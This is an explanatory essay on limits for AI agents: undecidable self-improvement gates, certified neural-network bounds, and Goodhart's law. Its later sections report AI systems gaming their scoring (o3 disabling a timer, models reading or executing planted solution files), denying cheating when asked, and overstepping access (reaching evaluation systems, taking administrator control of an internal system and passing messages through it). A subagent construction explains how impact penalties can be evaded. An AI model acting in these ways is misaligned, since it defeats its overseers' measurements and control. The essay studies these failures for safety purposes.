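The proof turns any such procedure into a solution to Turing's problem. Given a tool that always recognizes squaring programs, we could find out whether a program A stops by writing a new program that runs A, discards the result, and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares if A stops and returns nothing if A runs forever, so the tool's answer would show whether A stops. The argument also works if the last step is "delete the customer's files" and A runs in a simulation where it can't delete anything itself. So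 no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever delete those files.

The theorem doesn't cover a step limit, because a step limit depends on how a program runs as well as on what it returns. Two programs can both return squares, one in ten steps and the other in ten thousand. Whether a program stops within T steps on every possible input is decidable, because a program can read at most T symbols of its input in T steps, so a checker only has to try inputs up to that length. With T = 100 and binary inputs, that is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ cases, too many to try in practice.

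This contrast is really between bounded and unbounded questions. Whether a counter in an agent's own memory will ever exceed 10 is a question about an internal variable, but it is as undecidable as the question about the files. If a program runs A and then sets the counter to 11, predicting whether the counter will exceed 10 requires knowing whether A halts.

Designers have several ways around the theorem. They can enforce a limit without predicting anything, as a budget layer does when it blocks the next step. They can accept only programs that belong to a restricted family or come with a proof, though this excludes some good programs. They can also work with systems simple enough to analyze completely, such as a robot joint, whose viability condition covers every later moment with a single formula.

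### A program that is good if rejected

An agent that modifies itself needs a gate that decides which changes to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether an automatic gate could always reach a decision while being both sound (accepting only real improvements) and complete (accepting all of them). Their simplest score for a program, J, is 1 if the program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

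Let p be the current program, and suppose it outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Now consider a candidate q that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

| Gate's decision | Output of q | Is q better than p? | The gate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | It accepts a change that is no improvement |
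| Reject | 1 | Yes | It rejects a real improvement |

The gate is wrong either way, so it can't be both sound and complete. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to construct programs that, like q, refer to their own text. The argument extends to any score that depends only on what a program computes, such as its average reward in a simulated environment, as long as some program scores higher than another.

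As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, "better than p" is a property of what q computes. Their construction adds a concrete candidate that defeats the gate. It also resembles a practical problem in which an agent that can predict its evaluator can tailor its proposals to the evaluator instead of to the task.

They also show that no search program can do an easier job than judging every candidate, which is to return one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, even if the program can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the first candidate outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other candidate is a copy of p. If the search program picks the first candidate or a copy of p, it has not returned an improvement. If it returns nothing, it has missed the first candidate, which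 is then better than p. The researchers formalized these theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language.

These are worst-case results, so useful gates are still possible. A gate can trivially be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. A more useful gate requires a proof of improvement with each proposal, as a Gödel machine does. Such a gate is sound if its proof system is, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements. For example, if p runs forever, any program that outputs 1 is better than p. Proving this requires proving that p never outputs 1, which no sound proof system can do for every program that runs forever.

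### Randomized gates, hidden gates and human review

Real evaluators often involve chance, and a proposer may not have access to their code. Moser and colleagues considered whether either fact changes the result.

Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. Because it always stops, it can use only finitely many coin sequences on a given proposal, so an ordinary program can try them all and give the more likely answer. For example, if the gate flips three coins and accepts in six of the eight cases, the program accepts. This program would be a perfect gate without any randomness. No such gate exists, so the coin-flipping gate can't exist either.

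Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to build, since a proposer needs the gate's code to construct it. The candidate still exists, so no guarantee can cover every proposal. A proposer can also learn to predict a hidden gate by querying it, observing its decisions or reading leaked reviews. Giving the gate a memory doesn't solve the problem, because for each state of its memory, some candidate defeats it.

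The theorems don't apply to human reviewers, because a person is not a program that always stops with an answer. This leaves open whether people can do better, but it isn't evidence that they do. A reviewer with an hour to read ten thousand lines of code will miss things for lack of time.

### Bounded time and finitely many proposals

The guarantees return once the gate limits what it has to evaluate. Define the bounded score J_T as 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A gate can compute it by running the program for T steps. If the gate also considers at most B proposals and allows T_E steps to generate each one, it can check them all and return the first with a higher bounded score than p. With T = 1,000, B = 20 and T_E = 500, the simulations take at most

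1,000 + 20 × (500 + 1,000) = 31,000 steps

The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it has to run the whole gate before it can return an answer. The gate may run several simulations of T steps each, so a candidate that contains the gate runs out of time and scores 0. Any bound that the gate can compute in advance is enough, even if it isn't a constant.

Moser and colleagues extend this to agents that interact with an environment. A program can compute the agent's expected reward exactly if the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite, the agent has a time limit at each step, and the environment's probabilities and rewards are known fractions. An outcome can therefore be decidable too. The computation may be enormous, because ten possible observations at each of 20 steps give up to 10²⁰ histories. The assumption of a known environment is harder to satisfy, since nobody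 knows the exact probabilities of what people in a warehouse, for example, will do next.

### Three accepted updates that make an agent worse

A guarantee about the bounded score does not apply to the true score. Moser and colleagues show how far the two can diverge by constructing a series of updates that a perfect gate for the bounded score would accept, even though each one makes the agent worse.

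Suppose an agent has six tasks and a benchmark stops each task after T steps. The original agent, p₀, can solve all six but needs slightly more than T steps for each. Every update speeds up one slow task enough to finish in time but makes the agent fail another.

| Agent | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
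| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because the bounded score rises from 0 to 3, even though the true score falls from 6 to 3. The benchmark scores a task that the agent solves too late the same as one it fails, so the losses don't lower the bounded score.

No candidate in this series refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. The time limit that defeats the self-referring program also hides the damage. The statistical gates in the previous section have the same weakness, since more test data would only strengthen the evidence that the benchmark score had gone up.

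A simple remedy in this example is to test the agents occasionally with a longer time limit. If the limit is long enough for the slow solutions to finish, the scores are 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the gate would reject the first update. It is still unknown how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

### An interval through one neuron

Neural networks are easier to analyze than arbitrary programs. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always finishes. It has far too many possible inputs to test one by one, but interval bounds cover a whole range of inputs in a single calculation.

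Consider a neuron with two inputs that computes

a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.7)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Let x₁ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum inside the brackets is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, and largest in the opposite case:

- Lowest value: 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.2
- Highest value: 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.4

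After ReLU, the activation lies between 0 and 0.4. This proves that it stays below a cap of 0.5 for every input in the range, including untested ones.

For a full layer with weights W and offsets b, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the same rule as

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

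Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the layer's inputs, W⁺ keeps only the positive weights, and W⁻ keeps only the negative ones. The output intervals become the input intervals for the next layer.

The intervals tend to become too wide in deeper networks, because the method does not record how the numbers depend on each other. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute their sum and their difference. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval bounds give a range of −4 to 4. But (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A checker that used intervals could not confirm a cap of 3 on this output, although the output never exceeds 2.

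Interval bounds are therefore sound but incomplete. They never certify a false limit, but they can fail to certify a true one. Tighter methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the original inputs. For the neuron in the first example, whose sum z lies between −0.2 and 0.4, one such bound is

ReLU(z) ≤ ⅔ · (z + 0.2)

Since z is still written in terms of x₁ and x₂, later layers can cancel terms that intervals would count twice.

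A complete method also splits the problem into cases. If a neuron's sum may be positive or negative, the method considers each case separately, because ReLU is linear in each. With 30 such neurons, there can be 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. The problem is decidable but NP-complete, and complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case.

### How far certified bounds scale

The annual VNN-COMP competition shows what these methods can handle. Its problems mostly concern a network's outputs, such as whether small changes to an image can change its label, but to solve them the leading methods compute bounds on the intermediate activations. The competition grew from seven tools and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen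 and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. One set of problems tests image classifiers built as vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. These networks had at most 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed them reduced the number of layers to make them easier to verify.

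In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. However, people had chosen these problems with the tools' abilities in mind. Ladner and colleagues describe another test, which used six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN left 5% of the 60,000 problems unsettled, and 14% of those for the hardest network.

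Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin checked a network whose largest layer needed about 4 GB for its weights alone, and the whole check took about 27 GB. Splitting the calculation across two processors halved the memory each one needed, but in deeper networks their method had to use plain intervals in places. For one six-layer network, the resulting bounds were valid but differed from the single-processor ones by up to 792, which made them far too loose to be useful. Splitting only the storage of the weights gave identical bounds and reduced peak memory by 34–39%.

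*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied certified bounds to the internal workings of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each of GPT-2's attention heads assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on. The researchers asked whether the token with the largest weight stays the same when every number in the network's input vectors shifts by up to ε.

| Model and layer | ε | Certified by their method | Certified by plain intervals | No counterexample found by search | Time per input |
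|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 52.3% | 72.7% | about 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 26.9% | 78.1% | about 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 10.7% | 90.9% | about 2,700 s |

The search gives an upper limit on what any method could certify. The certificates come close to that limit in the first layer, but the gap is large in the second layer and even larger in the bigger model. A single input took about 45 minutes on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

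The permitted changes are also tiny. The researchers estimate that a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token replacement, so the certificates don't cover changing even one word. Beyond the first layer, the certificates also depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. A search of 450 cases found no counterexample, which is good evidence but not proof.

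The method is still informative about individual parts of a network. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated words. At ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify the behavior of one head on all 60 test sentences, but could certify the other on only one sentence. A label such as "repeated-word detector" can fit two components equally well on ordinary inputs but be much less reliable for one of them.

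These methods are far from being able to certify that a frontier language model's activations stay within a cap on all realistic inputs. Clamping an activation while the model runs requires no such proof, because the program overwrites any value that breaks the limit. Activation capping does this along the Assistant Axis.

### Metered and interpreted variables

The usual example of an easy check is an agent's speed, and the usual example of a hard one is whether it caused an injury. These examples differ in two ways. Speed is part of the agent's own state and can be measured with an instrument, while injury is an outcome and takes interpretation to identify. Looking at internal states that need interpretation and outcomes that can be measured helps show which difference matters.

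| | Metered | Interpreted |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Joint angle | "Assistant-like" activations |
| Outcome | Balance of a customer's bank account | "Harmless" |

How easily we can check whether a constraint currently holds depends more on whether its variable can be measured directly or must be interpreted than on whether the variable is internal to the agent or an outcome in the world. The customer's account is outside the agent, unlike the agent's own spending budget, but one query to the bank shows whether it holds at least $500. Being "Assistant-like" is a property of the agent's own state, but no instrument measures it directly. An activation's position on the Assistant Axis is an exact number, but it only roughly predicts whether the model will give harmful answers.

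The two kinds of variable also have different kinds of error. If a joint sensor is accurate to within 0.002 rad, a controller can enforce a limit of 1.5 rad by stopping at 1.498. There is no similar margin for wrong judgments about harm. Suppose a judge classifies 92% of harmful answers and 92% of harmless ones correctly, and 1% of answers are harmful. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 92 of the 100 harmful ones and misses the other eight. It also flags 792 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in ten is correct.

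Every measurement involves interpretation, but some involve more than others. A joint sensor converts an electrical signal into an angle, and a bank balance depends on rules about pending payments. An engineer can still check the sensor against a second instrument, and a bank can reconcile its ledger with the transactions. People who disagree about whether a reply was harmless may not settle the matter even when they have all the same evidence.

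Sometimes a designer can replace an outcome that needs interpretation with one that can be measured. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to wash a cup. Completing every washing motion doesn't establish that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion, such as a limit on the residue left on the cup. This limit is easy to check, but the check measures residue, and somebody still has to decide how much residue counts as clean.

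The common claim is more accurate for guarantees about the future. A program can guarantee that an agent withdraws no more than $100 from the customer's account by blocking any larger withdrawal, but it can't guarantee that the balance stays above $500, because the customer may spend the money or a deposit may fail to arrive. Both quantities are measured, but the agent controls only its withdrawals. The insulin budget was easier to enforce than a limit on blood sugar for the same reason.

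An internal constraint is easier to guarantee in advance when the variable is metered and the agent, or a layer around it, controls what happens next. When the variable is a number interpreted as a sign of some property, the guarantee covers only the number. For example, a clamp can keep an activation above its threshold at every step, but the model may still not be "assistant-like".

### What each check must trust

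Even the simplest check relies on something it doesn't test itself.

| Constraint | What the checker reads | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle below a limit | Joint sensor | The sensor's calibration and delay |
| Token use within a budget | The provider's usage report | The provider's meter, and a boundary that includes subagents |
| Certified cap on an activation | The network's weights and a range of inputs | The verifier, the arithmetic, and that real inputs stay in range |
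| "Assistant-like" activations | Position along one direction | The model of what that direction means |
| Customer's balance above $500 | The bank's ledger | The bank's records, and a boundary that includes the right accounts |
| "Harmless" | A person's or a model's judgment | The judge's model of harm, and that the harm has already appeared |

The reliability of a sensor or meter is the easiest thing to test, because comparing its readings with a second instrument or an invoice can reveal errors. Delay also makes readings inaccurate. If a joint turns at 1 rad/s and its sensor reports 10 milliseconds late, the reading is off by 0.01 rad.

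The reliability of a mathematical proof also depends on the software that produced it. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one such result, and a new tool with a late bug had 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. But the organizers usually have no independent answer to compare the tools' results with, so they would not notice an error that all the tools shared. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

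Rounding creates another gap, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while real networks compute with rounded numbers. A counterexample very close to a limit can therefore appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network. The organizers now fix the software version and put results that miss by no more than 0.0001 into a separate category. An operator can allow for rounding by certifying a slightly stricter cap than the one required.

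A certificate is also useless if the network being run isn't the one the verifier examined. A customer who rents a model from a company normally can't inspect its weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let the company prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes one such system, zkGPT, which produces a proof of about 101 KB for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds but doesn't yet handle long generated texts. With such a proof, the customer might not have to take the company's word for which model it ran, but would still have to trust whoever decided what that model's activations mean.

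## How a constraint can be met while its purpose fails

An agent can pass every check on a limit even though the limit fails to protect anyone. This can happen without bad intent. The limited quantity may not track what people care about, as when a warehouse robot limited to 0.25 m/s topples a tall stack onto someone. The measurement may be wrong, as when the robot has larger wheels than its speed sensor assumes and drives faster than the reading. Or the activity may move to something the limit doesn't cover, as when the robot pushes a loaded cart down a ramp and the cart travels at 2 m/s.

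### When the proxy comes apart from its purpose

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing that version. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later divided the law into four forms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains as four ways a proxy can fail.

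Suppose a warehouse manager wants fewer close calls between robots and people. Close calls are hard to count, so the manager counts hard stops, meaning any braking above 3 m/s². The average robot has 8 hard stops and 4 close calls a week, and robots with fewer hard stops have proportionally fewer close calls. The manager caps each robot at 2 hard stops a week and expects its close calls to fall to 1.

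| Form | How a robot meets the cap | Hard stops | Close calls expected | Actual close calls per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It has a lucky week | 2 | 1 | 2.5 in the long run |
| Extremal | It never brakes hard, even for people | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Causal | A technician weakens its brakes | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adversarial | It learns to brake at 2.9 m/s² | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the regressional case, half of the variation between robots is luck. A robot that was 6 stops below average should therefore be about 3 below average in the long run, which means 5 hard stops and 2.5 close calls. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as the easiest to beat, because a manager who knows how much luck is involved can correct for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the manager had data only on robots that brake for people, and the pattern reverses for a robot that doesn't brake for them.

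The causal form arises because close calls lead to hard stops and not the other way around, so removing the stops does not prevent the close calls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model trained to predict answer quality may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial form, the agent exploits the proxy, in the case of hard stops by finding the threshold at which the counter starts counting. According to the 2022 paper, its models were too weak for such strategies, but later ones would probably manage them.

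The damage a proxy does also depends on its rare, large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. As a simplified case, suppose an agent searches 10,000 plans for the one with the best safety score, and true safety follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the score is exact, the chosen plan averages about 3.9 above the mean. If the score is 100 points too high for one plan in a thousand, the agent chooses among those ten or so plans, and its choice averages only about 1.5 above the mean. If the errors occur mostly on dangerous plans, the choice can be worse than a random one.

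A cap puts less pressure on a proxy than a reward does, since an agent gains nothing by going further below the cap. But the task reward still favors whichever permitted plan delivers the most boxes, and that plan may be dangerous in a way the cap doesn't measure. Constraints on internal state are more prone to this problem because nearly all of them are proxies by design. A constraint on effects, such as a rule against injury, becomes a proxy only if somebody replaces injury with something easier to measure.

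### When the measurement is corrupted

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, describes a task in which o3, an OpenAI model, was asked to write a fast calculation for a graphics processor and was scored on its running time. The program o3 submitted found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed. It also switched off the synchronization that the timer needed, so it appeared to run almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fit the user's intentions, and each time it answered no.

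Running time is metered, and the agent wrote the program itself, so this limit should have been easy to check. The limit failed because the program could access the timer, much as the AI Scientist could apparently access its own time limit.

METR found this kind of behavior in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where the model could see the whole scoring function. Asking it to stop hardly helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports METR's results for one task. On that task, o3 planned to game the scoring in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. Each prompt had 20 runs, so the increase from 80% to 95% is only three runs.

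*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, the model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the grading program checks only the summaries' format and length. A model games the task by inventing a summary for the empty file. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

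Every frontier model tested gamed at least some runs in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In four pairs of open models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the training raised the rate by 32% to 170%. Averaged over models, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

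Most of those models date from 2025. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested newer models on 89 programming tasks in August 2026. They left the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could open, and software recorded every access. The table shows the share of runs in which each model used the folder.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to access solution or test files | Told not to read the folder |
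|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column includes behavior that the task instructions didn't forbid. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Roth and colleagues point out that the second column is the most realistic, because a designer can usually ask for honest work but can't list exploits that nobody has found yet. All the figures are minimums for gaming overall, because the software recorded only access to the planted files.

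Gaming can make a measurement almost useless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*).

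OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. This is a large improvement on one test, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

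Asking an agent about its internal state is a poor substitute for measuring that state reliably. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat. When asked afterward, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Corrupted measurements can undermine both internal and outcome constraints, and the agent's access to the instrument matters more than the kind of constraint. A robot's owner can seal a wheel sensor, but a software agent often runs on the same machine as the program that measures it. Outcomes also have to be observed, and an agent can mislead the observer. Rogero recounts an early example in which a simulated claw was supposed to grasp a ball but only hovered in front of it, which fooled the person watching.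 Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its shortcuts, as Google's accidental penalty did.

### When the activity moves elsewhere

An agent can respond to a limit by doing the same thing another way. The strictest instruction in Roth and colleagues' test told models not to read the contents of the folder. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the solution and test files there, then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but did not mention running them. Rogero describes a similar case at the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. When the team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

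A constraint on outcomes can be met while its purpose fails if it covers only a list of outcomes, because harm can shift to something that isn't on the list. With an internal constraint, the restricted activity can also move outside the agent. The simplest case is a budget that doesn't count what subagents use, and splitting one budget among them closes that gap. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a similar gap undermines penalties on an agent's power, even though these penalties are meant to limit its effects on the world.

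### A robot that builds a helper

Armstrong's main target is attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changes in how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. In the worked example in *Appendix*, a robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that steps into one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

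To discourage this, the designer adds one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. Suppose this goal is worth 1 and each turn of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, so it needs three turns to reach the red button, and the goal is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving one step closer to the teleporter raises the value to 0.81, and moving one step away lowers it to about 0.656. Either change incurs a penalty. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter, and never becomes powerful.

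Now suppose there are spare parts nearby, and the robot builds a helper without moving closer to a teleporter or farther away. The auxiliary goal is still worth 0.729, because the robot's fastest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter on its own. It can program the helper to stand still for the first few turns, so that switching it on doesn't change the value either. From then on the robot does nothing, while the helper steps into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. If the reward requires the robot to be there in person, the helper can carry the robot. The robot gets more reward by building the helper whenever doing so saves enough time compared with the zigzag walk.

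Under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing, an idle robot is never penalized. The ordinary inaction baseline compares the robot's power with what it would have been if the robot had never acted, so the helper has to keep that power at 0.729 to avoid a penalty. It can do this by committing to bring the robot to the red button in exactly three turns if the robot ever asks. The robot never asks, but the penalty depends on what it could do, so its measured power stays the same. The helper could take the robot apart and still keep the commitment.

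### Which rules survive

The result under the ordinary inaction baseline depends on the type of rule. Let P(agent) be the most the agent could achieve toward X, given how the helper would react, and P(pair) the most both could achieve if both tried. Together they can do anything the agent could bring about alone, so

P(pair) ≥ P(agent)

A minimum on the agent's ability therefore also sets a minimum on the pair's ability, but a maximum on the agent's does not limit the pair's.

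| Rule for the agent | What the agent and helper can do together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the ability to do X" | At least as much as the agent alone | Survives |
| "Never have the ability to do X" | X, if the helper has the ability and the agent doesn't control it | Undone |
| "Keep the ability to do X constant" | More than before, but not less | Half undone |

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* tests these rules in a room where a robot can walk to the red button. To see why the first rule survives, suppose the robot has the only pair of legs. If it gives them to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the button and incurs a penalty. It can give them to an obedient helper without penalty, because it can still have the button pressed.

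For the second rule, suppose the robot starts eight turns from the button, which gives it a value of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and may not exceed that value. Its helper can walk right past the button. A robot in the helper's place would have a value of 0.9 and a large penalty, but the first robot is still eight turns away, so its value stays at 0.43. The helper still can't be about to step on the button, because the robot could then get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, which would raise its value above the limit. The rule has therefore weakened from a ban on being able to press the button to a ban on pressing it.

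Armstrong compares the third rule to a limit on how much cash someone can carry in their pocket. A person can stay under the limit by spending cash and still carry a bank card.

Attainable utility preservation is a rule of the third type. The helper undoes the half of it that penalizes gains in power, which Turner and colleagues had included to discourage resistance to shutdown. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so the helper can't get around it under the ordinary inaction baseline, but under the stepwise baseline a helper can get around all three rules.

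Armstrong designed these loopholes by hand in small grid worlds, so they don't show that a trained agent would find one. A larger set of auxiliary goals would make a suitable helper harder to build. But a more capable agent would have more ways to build one, and the helper only has to reduce the penalty.

### Why the penalty refers to "me"

Any measure of power has to specify whose choices it varies. The value of an auxiliary goal is the reward this agent could collect if it pursued that goal from now on. The calculation varies only the agent's own choices and treats everything else, including the helper, as part of the world.

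The obvious repair, varying the helper's choices too, requires the designer to define in advance what counts as a helper. In Armstrong's example, the robot sends a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a very simple helper programmed only to go straight is hardly different.

If the helper obeys whenever the robot shouts "go south", the robot can have the button pressed, and its measured power rises. To escape the penalty, the robot therefore has to give up some control over the helper. This is only a partial safeguard, because it leaves the operator with a powerful machine that even its maker doesn't fully control.

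The robot can also evade the penalty without a helper by restricting itself. If it disables its own ability to turn, it can walk past the red button without penalty, because it can no longer turn toward the button.

Every internal constraint likewise refers to one agent. The condition g(x) ≤ 0 applies only to that agent's variables, and a helper's speed, spending and activations belong to the rest of the world. The cart on the ramp doesn't break the agent's speed limit, and an agent that may not rewrite itself can write a new program. Most internal constraints are maximums, which a helper can defeat. Even a minimum is safe only for quantities like ability, where the agent and helper together have at least as much as the agent alone. A language model required to keep its "assistant-like" activations above a minimum could pass a request to a copy without that requirement.

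Constraints on an agent's internal state are more likely than constraints on effects to fail when the activity moves to another agent or device. A rule that counts every injury in a building applies whether a robot, a cart or a helper caused it. If someone narrows the rule to injuries "caused by the robot", it becomes vulnerable too, because it again refers to only one agent.

### Replies to the subagent argument

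One reply is to count building the helper as an effect. The penalty can compare a simulated future in which the agent builds the helper and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from the start. The first future includes the helper's later actions. Armstrong finds that once the helper exists, using inaction throughout the comparison amounts to using the ordinary inaction baseline. That is stricter than the simple stepwise version, but the penalty still measures only the first agent's power, so the helper can keep that measurement constant.

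The penalty would have to measure changes in the world directly to count the helper's own power. It would then be an outcome constraint, with the difficulties of choosing a baseline and predicting distant effects. It would also discourage the agent from building useful things, because a new conveyor belt changes what is possible in a warehouse much as a helper does.

Designers can instead extend the limit to whatever the agent creates. This works well when every new subagent has to pass through the same software, as with a shared token budget, but is much harder when an agent can hire people, persuade them or start machines. A commenter under Armstrong's post asks who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age and much else, and people use complicated rules to settle such questions.

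The definition of "creates" must be broad enough to include the boulder but narrow enough to exclude people. The same commenter considers removing the penalty's comparison with doing nothing, because the helper exploits that comparison. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish a person from a helper. Turner disagrees that responsibility is the right concept and expects a simpler solution, but under *Appendix* called the gap between measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

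The third option is for operators to set the boundary from outside by controlling which files, networks, accounts and materials the agent can reach. They then don't have to define what counts as a helper, because nothing inside the boundary can get out, whoever built it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides evidence that closing off routes to exploits works. In one task, o3 found a folder of grading data and copied the answers from it. When the folder was removed, o3 solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, such changes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering the success rate.

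These were known routes in a closed test environment, and a capable agent may find others. A setup error made one of AISI's cybersecurity tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and it eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. It failed because those systems were secure. At OpenAI, according to Rogero, models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI closed the gaps in July 2026, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

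An outside boundary also makes an agent less useful. An agent without network access can't order a spare wheel, and a robot without access to parts can't repair a shelf. Each exception that allows such work also gives the agent something it might use to build or hire a helper.

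## What each kind of constraint leaves uncovered

Suppose an agent obeys its constraints honestly, without exploiting a proxy, tampering with a meter or passing forbidden work to a subagent. An internal constraint still allows any harm the agent can do within that constraint's limits, and an outcome constraint allows any harm outside the outcomes it covers.

### Harm within the limits

A cap on a resource limits harm only if something also bounds the harm that each unit of the resource can do. If an agent can do at most h units of harm per dollar and may spend B dollars, then

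harm ≤ h · B

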